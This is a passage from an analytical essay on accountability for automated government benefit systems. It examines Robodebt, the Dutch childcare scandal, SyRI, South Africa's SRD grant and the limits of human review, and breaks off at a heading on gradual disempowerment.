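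A statute would be better than a promise, because a later central bank governor could change her mind but couldn't repeal a law. Still, neither would stop a ministry from restricting the payments it makes by other means. From 2016 Australia put 80% of some people's welfare on an ordinary payment card that didn't work for alcohol or gambling. The scheme ended in 2023, after the national auditor found that the department hadn't shown the scheme was meeting its aims. The European and British commitments would prevent central banks from restricting everyone's money, but people who live on benefits would also need limits on the agency that pays them.

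### Cash, rival providers, notice and appeal

Cash carries no conditions and nobody can freeze it remotely, but it protects people only if they can get it. A Chandigarh recipient can't convert her food money to cash, and a Canadian with a frozen account could spend only the cash he already had. For people who are paid electronically, the right to withdraw money matters as much as the existence of cash.

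Switching banks doesn't remove the conditions on purpose-bound money, because they apply whichever of India's 19 wallet-supplying banks a person uses. Switching may also become less useful to people with ordinary accounts. India is building a registry of suspicious transactions to help banks turn away fraudsters, and the Reserve Bank of India plans to explore linking it with MuleHunter.ai. One bank's error could then lead other banks to turn away an innocent customer.

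Advance notice gives people time to move their direct debits before an account closes, or to find the payslip that shows they don't owe an old debt. In these cases, a few weeks' delay rarely matters to the bank or the agency. But when a theft is suspected to be in progress, the delay would give the thief time to empty the account.

An appeal before the decision takes effect protects people most, but it costs money. Suppose the benefits agency wants to stop 1,000 payments of $650 a month, and appeals take two months. If it keeps paying and 600 of the people turn out to be ineligible, it pays them $780,000 that it may never recover. The other 400 each receive the $1,300 they are entitled to. If it stops paying at once, it saves the $780,000, but 400 eligible people go two months without their benefit. Parliament could reasonably choose either policy for a benefit that supplements other income,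 but stopping payments at once is very hard to defend when people need the money for food and rent.

When an account must be frozen immediately, the law can limit the harm done before an appeal is heard. In England, a magistrate can freeze an account that may hold the proceeds of crime without warning its owner, but the court can let the owner withdraw reasonable living expenses. An agency or bank could follow the same principle and let a freeze lapse after a few days unless someone with the authority to lift it reviews the case and renews it. Purpose-bound money could have similar protection built in. For example, a government could program a food token that normally expires after a month to stay valid while a complaint is open.

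## How automated benefit systems failed and who answered for it

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government demanded that about 433,000 people repay benefit debts, with no lawful basis for the claims. Some people think automated benefit systems escape democratic control, while others think the law can hold their operators to account. The public record of the Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, is detailed enough to test these views. So are the records of a childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, a Dutch fraud-detection system called SyRI, and a grant for the very poor in South Africa. For each case, we ask what the system did and for how long, who exposed it, which forum acted, what the victims received, and what happened to the people responsible.

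### How Robodebt created debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit for each fortnight on what she earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed only her total earnings over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt averaged that total across the period and treated the result as her income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and receives benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which assigns her A$1,000 in each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

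| Half of the year | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit she received | Benefit according to the averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | None claimed |
| Second, on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$100 |

The program finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and creates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the later public inquiry, found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely steady income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many also received benefits for only part of the year. Whiteford wrote on the website Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students,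 because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The calculation followed a fixed rule, and anyone could do it on paper. Officials had sometimes used averages before, but Robodebt removed most of the human checking and applied the method to hundreds of thousands of people. When the averaged income didn't match what a person had reported, the department asked her to explain the difference. If she couldn't, often because she no longer had payslips from years earlier, it declared that she owed a debt. It could then reduce her future benefits, take her tax refund or take money from her bank account. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account in 2017 without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

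Altogether the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Some of those people did owe money once officials recalculated their debts from real earnings, but the government had no right to claim it based on averaged earnings alone.

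### Why the warnings didn't stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required assessments to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a memo stating that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It left out the word "averaging" and claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the plan as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

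In this case, the officials who wrote the proposal kept the policy choice from Cabinet through the proposal's plain-English wording. Critics of automation worry that officials make such choices in code, where nobody notices them.

Several forums then looked at the scheme without stopping it. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, as Beach and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* both record. But these were unpublished first-level decisions, and each settled only one person's debt. The department could accept each defeat and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. By not appealing, it also avoided a public ruling from a higher level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but a senior official misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice.

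Publicity didn't stop Robodebt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of payments from 2016, had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power. It also concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent by the start of 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

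The scheme ended when the government was challenged in courts whose rulings it had to follow. On 19 November 2019, lawyers filed a class action, a joint claim on behalf of everyone affected. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone that month, then conceded in a separate case that one woman's debt was unlawful.

### What Robodebt's victims received

The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2021 it also settled the class action for A$112 million. Split equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, that would have been less than A$300 each.

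A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022. Without it, the settlement might have ended the matter. The commission could compel evidence, and it obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The victims' lawyers had not had access to many of these documents in 2021. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and two victims applied to reopen the settlement.

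In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the costs of funding the case. People who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can take A$1,750 each without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 each if they show that the demand harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

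Only about 116,000 people had registered by March 2026, and one objector pointed out that the first settlement had required no registration. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should reach people by March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028. Someone who received a false demand in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for full compensation.

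### What happened to the ministers and officials

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*). She found that Morrison had taken a misleading proposal to Cabinet without asking why legislation was no longer said to be needed. Morrison and Tudge both rejected her findings. The government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, at least in principle, but the general framework for automated decisions was still only a plan in mid-2026.

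Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission declined to investigate in June 2024. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the commission argued that the inquiry had already examined their conduct and that the commission could not impose sanctions. It reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

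In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the department that ran the scheme. ACOSS (2026), an umbrella body for welfare organisations, reported this outcome with dismay.

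The commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because prosecutors couldn't use key admissions from its investigation. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption commissions can force people to answer questions, but courts can't use the answers to convict them. Using this power gave the public an explanation, but it also made prosecution less likely.

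The Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the code of conduct. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that possible sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion, but the service couldn't demote people who had already left. The government has since published the sealed chapter, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that all the investigations the chapter recommended are complete.

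The state was much easier to hold responsible than individual officials. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the government liable for what its officials did. A claim that an official had abused her office requires proof of what she knew or recklessly ignored. This is the usual outcome when many people are involved, but it doesn't support the idea of a responsibility gap, because the program did exactly what people had told it to do.

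### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a learned model. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used it to estimate which parents' applications for its childcare benefit were likely to be wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, developers trained the model on past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect, and officials then checked the new applications with the highest scores.

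The model gave applicants a higher score if they did not have Dutch nationality. A mother could therefore face more suspicion than another with the same income and nursery bill because she was not Dutch. The tax authority stopped using nationality this way in 2018, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the practice had been unlawful and discriminatory.

The tax authority scrutinised parents with high scores, and its harsh reading of the law then caused much of the harm. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, leaving a mother to pay €1,000. If she can prove only €900 of that payment, a proportional rule would give her 90% of €9,900, or €8,910, and she would have to return €90. The tax authority demanded the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this approach until October 2019. Before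 then, judges usually agreed with the tax authority when parents went to court.

Officials also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. The compensation figures don't separate these parents from those the model flagged, so it would be wrong to attribute all the harm to AI.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez had been defending parents since 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families. In March that year Sandra Palmen, an adviser inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors ignored it. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two persistent members of parliament, uncovered the rest. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"),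 found that officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed.

The political consequences were larger in the Netherlands than in Australia. A junior finance minister resigned in 2019, and the whole government resigned in January 2021. But an election was already due two months later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it and he led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality and €3.7 million for an illegal blacklist, but these fines moved public money from one part of the state to another.

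Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of compensation. About 69,000 people have applied and the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to the Dutch government notice *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). Each victim gets at least €30,000, according to another Rijksoverheid notice, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), and the average payment is above €40,000.

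These sums are far larger than Australia's A$1,750, but light checks on who received them caused a different problem. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved in assessing parents told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 of them as victims. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The ministry won't ask for the money back. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

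Carefully assessing each case is too slow to be a complete solution. In March 2026, about 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission to assess their actual losses, such as a home or a job. At its existing pace, the last of them would have waited another 15 years. The government has asked them to switch to quicker routes that use standard amounts. One of those routes handles about 300 cases a month but needs to handle 675 to meet the government's target of making every offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

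The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one affected mother. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the tax authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, though part of the claim was justified. At one point a deduction from her wages left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of €3,718. The court reasoned that the state should have foreseen the harm to the whole family and had given too little weight to the children's interests. It treated the case as exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, three members of parliament from different parties, questioned the government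 about the ruling.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

Another court case in The Hague ended the Dutch system SyRI ("system risk indication") before anyone had shown that it had wrongly cost a particular person money. SyRI had a legal basis from 2014 and let public bodies combine their records, including those on work, taxes, benefits, housing, education and debts. Software compared these with a risk model to identify people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Cities used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

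Civil rights groups, two well-known writers and a trade union took the state to court. Alston, the United Nations expert, supported them with a written submission. The claimants could sue without finding somebody with a high score, which would have been difficult because the state didn't tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also denied that SyRI used self-learning methods. The court said it couldn't check this claim, so it is uncertain whether SyRI used fixed rules or a learned model.

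In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law had too few safeguards and made SyRI too hard to check. It also saw a risk that the system would treat people unfairly because they were poor or came from immigrant families. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal.

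Unlike in the Swedish school case, where secrecy worked against the plaintiffs, the Dutch court in the SyRI case held it against the state, which allowed the claimants to win without seeing the model. But SyRI's legal basis had been in force for six years, and nobody could establish how many people had been unjustifiably suspected.

### South Africa's grant for the very poor

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. New rules in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the automated result decisive. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the system checked applicants against government databases and looked for income in their bank accounts. These checks match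 records, and there is no sign that a machine-learning model made the decisions, despite the article's title.

The bank check could treat any deposit as income. If a woman with no earnings received R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for her niece, the deposit would exceed the income limit of R624, and she could lose R370 that she needs for food. Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. It has since recovered to about nine million, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). The government once estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group.

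The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only applications, the bank checks and the flawed database checks were unlawful. He also found that the online process had an "ulterior purpose", because the authorities had kept within their budget by making it hard for eligible people to get the grant. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, says the Treasury fixed the budget without estimating how many people would qualify, and the authorities then had to find ways to keep the numbers down.

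If Twala is right, the software reduced spending without any minister having to defend a spending cut. Refusing grants to half the eligible people would cause a public argument if it weren't done through an application form and a database check, which look like administration. The government says it was checking carefully to avoid paying people who weren't entitled, and that it can't afford to comply with the ruling.

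Individual appeals offered little protection because they also had to be made online and repeated the same database checks. The claimants say that the databases wrongly exclude people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals fail, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. The high failure rate is weak evidence that the original rejections were correct, because no official looked at new evidence. The institute also says that 10% to 15% of approved recipients aren't paid each month, as SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* reports. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit.

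The government appealed instead of changing the system. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa's R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. People who lost the grant because of a wrong match have received no general compensation, and no official appears to have been personally sanctioned.

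### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | SyRI | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Created debts from averaged income | Scored applications, after which officials stopped or reclaimed benefits | Flagged people for fraud checks | Refused grants after checking databases and bank accounts |
| Type of software | Fixed rules | Learned model, alongside harsh human decisions | Unknown, because the state kept it secret | Record matching, apparently by fixed rules |
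| Duration | 2015–2019 | Model in use 2013–2019 | Legal basis 2014–2020 | Current rules began in 2022, with an appeal pending |
| Who exposed it | Recipients, lawyers, journalists and tribunal members | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Civil rights groups | A think tank and campaigners |
| Forum that acted | Federal Court, then Royal Commission | Parliament, data protection authority and courts | Court in The Hague | High Court |
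| What victims received | Refunds, A$112 million, then up to A$475 million less funding costs | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | No compensation | No general compensation so far |
| Those responsible | Two corruption findings, 12 breaches of conduct rules, no prosecutions of the two | Government resigned, tax authority paid fines, no criminal investigation | No known personal sanctions | No known personal sanctions |

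In all four cases, a court or inquiry could identify a public body that had to answer for the software. This supports the defenders of law over Veitch, who claims that algorithms are escaping it. But the first forums to examine Robodebt and the childcare cases didn't stop the harm, and the later ones took years. The critics are right that secrecy explains much of the delay, but it doesn't explain all of it, since the Dutch administrative judges knew how harshly the tax authority was treating parents and allowed it.

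Collective action achieved much more than individual appeals. An Australian who won at the tribunal cleared only her own debt, while the class action ended the practice for everyone. The SyRI claimants and the South African campaigners could act without waiting for a recipient to understand the software. A right to an explanation would have helped some of these people, but even a recipient who knew exactly how averaging worked would have faced a department willing to lose her case and continue with the next one.

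Correction has been more common than punishment. Resignations and findings of corruption count as consequences in Bovens's sense, but they were rare, and no minister or official in these cases appears to have been convicted of a crime for what they did. Taxpayers pay the compensation and the fines. The expense may still persuade a finance ministry to check the next scheme more carefully, but an official who expects to have changed jobs by the time the money is due has less reason to worry.

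Four cases can't show how often automated benefit systems fail or how often somebody corrects them. Each became well known because journalists, lawyers or campaigners exposed it, so the sample leaves out failures that nobody noticed and probably makes correction look more common than it is. It also leaves out mistakes that an official fixed within a week, which may make correction look slower than it usually is. The sample doesn't cover systems still in dispute, such as Australia's aged-care assessment tool and Britain's model for choosing benefit claims to review.

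All four cases concern state payments in countries with independent courts and a free press. None involves adaptive steering, which gives people much less reason to call a lawyer.

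## Whether human review restores accountability

South Africans who appealed after losing the Social Relief of Distress grant were checked again against the same databases that had led to their rejection. Robodebt caused the most harm after officials removed most of the human checks. The obvious remedy in both cases is human review, in which a person with the authority to change an automated output checks it before or after it takes effect.

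A reviewer can recognise things the software can't, for instance that a R700 deposit was money from the claimant's sister for school shoes. She also gives the claimant somebody to argue with. But she works for the agency, so in Bovens's terms she is part of the actor and not a forum. She may correct a decision without the agency having to answer for anything, unless someone outside the agency learns what she found.

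### What a reviewer needs

An official who checks the claims that the wallet's risk model flags needs the authority to dismiss a flag and enough information to judge it. A score of 0.8 is not enough. She also needs time. If she has to clear 40 files in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, which may be too short. She has to know both benefit law and how the model tends to go wrong. Finally, disagreeing with the model must not put her at a disadvantage. If her manager asks her to justify every flag she dismisses but none that she confirms, she will learn to confirm them.

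Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of this into law for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

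Neither article mentions giving overseers time or protects those who keep disagreeing, although "support" could be read to include both. Neither sets the share of errors an overseer should catch. These duties, like the other high-risk rules, start in December 2027.

### How reviewers handle wrong advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He concluded from earlier experiments and field studies that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, and they are often wrong when they overrule the software. Green thinks the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the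 planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Later experiments mostly support him. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair. Participants followed both equally often, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

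Training reviewers may not stop them from accepting an AI's mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had been taught to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed each case with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got sound advice. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that participants trusted wrong answers nearly as much as right ones when the explanation was persuasive.

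However, in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The third tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean that reviewers can improve.

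None of these experiments reproduced an official's ordinary working day, with a backlog and a manager. Those pressures would probably make people defer more. But a caseworker can phone the claimant and ask questions, which participants in an experiment usually can't do.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system and its makers much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aeroplane they rarely had to fly by hand. Elish thinks that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to the design that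 had left them unprepared.

The official with 12 minutes per file is in a similar position. If she confirms a false flag and a family loses its rent money, the agency can truthfully say that a person made the decision. But she didn't choose the model, the threshold or the workload, so having her name on the file only appears to solve the problem of many hands.

### The aged-care tool that assessors could not overrule

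In November 2025 Australia introduced Support at Home, which pays for care so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that incorporates 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool's algorithm as rules-based, so it is not a learned model that keeps changing.

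The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. The designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support people who gave particular answers would need, and nobody has published evidence that the results match the care people turn out to need.

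The government tried the questionnaire on 22,002 people in 2023. A consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine funding. Its review, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), treated the possibility of a human making the final decision as an important consideration. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the system would work well enough without a human making that decision.

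The department removed the human decision anyway. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that its early guidance had promised assessors an override function. But just before the launch, the department told them to use the override only for certain other kinds of care, such as short-term programmes or a nursing home, and not to move anyone from, say, level 3 to level 4. According to an internal email from October 2025, assessment delegates, the officials who sign the approvals, "decide on the classification levels". But they had to use the prescribed method, which was the algorithm.

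There is a reasonable case for calculating funding from a questionnaire. Money is limited, and the department wanted two people with the same needs to get the same funding, whoever assessed them. Sparks and Jayaram would add that an older woman no longer has to make a good impression on her assessor. But a questionnaire can't cover everything about a person's health. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a parliamentary inquiry heard that what assessors typed into free-text fields did not count towards the result. An assessor could therefore record something important without affecting the funding.

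Liao counts 989 requests for reviews of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 under the old system in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those it ruled on, while most of the other requests were withdrawn or invalid. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and some of the changes may have come from corrected answers. Still, 59% is a poor record for decisions that the assessor in the room could not change.

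A correction can come too late to help. SBS News reported that John Wilson died in April 2026, three weeks before his funding came through. The government then made several small fixes. In June it created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. It also began a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities, but *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that the review left out human oversight. From late June, an assessment with an obvious input error could go back to the assessor. In July the government announced that assessors could refer complex cases to the department. Assessors could also change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still determined the funding.

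Under that arrangement, an assessor who thinks a woman needs level 5 but can't award it might be tempted to slightly exaggerate her confusion. She would get the right care, but the department's data on how well its algorithm worked would be false.

### What the Ombudsman found

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He also found, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. He considered the tool a "technological black box" without more transparency. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks earlier, but Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results.

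A fixed-rule system can therefore be as opaque to the people it affects as a learned model.

Anderson thought a reasonable person would not be confident that the system was fair and consistent. He also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created, as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. The department had defended the tool by citing its 2023 trials and later assessments, but he found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, on explaining and on monitoring automated decisions.

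The report is strong evidence that nobody could correct the algorithm properly. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm was usually wrong, because the investigation did not test whether its clinical results were correct or how often it made mistakes. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint from the report, made by a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

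Anderson recommended changing the law so that a delegate can substitute her own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In November a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

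Elish's argument fits what then happened to the assessors. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for forbidding them to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them responsible for wrong results. The department is partly right, because wrong answers do produce wrong funding. But UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department hadn't checked whether all the assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Its own poor supervision may have caused some of the errors it attributed to them.

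Changing the law won't be enough if the software and officials' habits stay the same. In 2022 Australia gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel the benefits of job seekers who had missed their obligations. Unlike officials in aged care, they had the legal authority to disagree. But nobody added this step to the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the officials didn't consider using their discretion either. The error went unnoticed for 17 months, until outside lawyers working on something else pointed it out, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

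### Britain's model for choosing whom to review

Britain's welfare department is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to examine in its Targeted Case Reviews. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says a member of staff, not the model, will always decide whether someone keeps their benefit. It also says these reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. Some of the model's criteria will stay secret so that people can't evade it.

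Being selected for review is a burden even if an official later concludes that the claim was correct. The claimant typically has to produce bank statements and answer questions about them, and may lose her payments if she doesn't respond.

The number of people in her position depends heavily on how rare wrong claims are. Suppose 2% of one million claims are wrong, and a model flags 80% of these but also 5% of the correct ones.

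| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct claims | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 65,000 flags, or about 25%, are right. Most are false even though the model seems accurate, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 and the model flags 5% of the correct ones. If it flagged only 1% of them, there would be 9,800 false flags, and 62% of all flags would be right.

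Suppose that officials review every flag and get nine out of ten right. They confirm 14,400 wrong claims but also rule against 4,900 people whose claims were correct, so about a quarter of the decisions against claimants are still mistaken. Review spares another 44,100 people a wrong decision, which is a large benefit, but they still have to go through the review.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that 21% of British reviews find a payment error, which need not be fraud. That is close to the 25% in the example, but the example's numbers are invented, and the British figure covers reviews in general rather than the new model. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how common errors are among all claims. If 10% of claims contain an error, reviewing the selected claims finds errors about twice as often as reviewing claims at random would, but if 20% do, the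 selection adds almost nothing.

Officials who check flagged claims one at a time can't easily notice bias in which claims are flagged. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside Britain. Each of those flags could have looked reasonable to the official who opened the file. The pattern shows up only in the combined records, as with the wallet's electrician's course.

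### Testing the reviewers

Human review works best on mistakes that one person can see in one file, such as a gift counted as income, provided the reviewer can correct them before payments stop. It can't fix an unlawful rule or a badly chosen threshold. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a reviewer who checked the arithmetic perfectly would still have approved unlawful debts.

An agency can test whether its reviewers make a difference. It could mix 100 files with known false flags into their ordinary work and count how many they dismiss. Dismissing 95 would show that they catch most of these errors, but if they dismiss only 30, the model is in effect making most of the decisions, and a European court might well conclude that the agency "draws strongly" on the score, as in the SCHUFA case. The agency could also have officials record their own view of some claims before they see the score, to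 learn how often the score changes their minds.

Records of disagreement are useful to people outside the agency too. If Australian assessors had been able to overrule the tool and give their reasons, a cluster of overrides for motor neurone disease might have revealed that problem within weeks, and an ombudsman could have asked for the figures. The department couldn't answer when the parliamentary inquiry asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

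When a reviewer misses a wrong decision, a forum such as a court or parliamentary committee should first examine the conditions she worked under. An official who had 12 minutes to review a score that came without reasons can explain very little. The managers who set her workload and bought the model have more to explain. If the agency disciplines only her, the next official will work under the same conditions.

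## Whether control can be taken back once handed over

The Australian department whose software was unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments took almost ten months to pause it, although the department knew about the fault and had full authority to stop the software. Some researchers fear that as AI takes over more of the work of governments and companies, people will find it harder, and eventually impossible, to take back control.

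### The argument for gradual disempowerment

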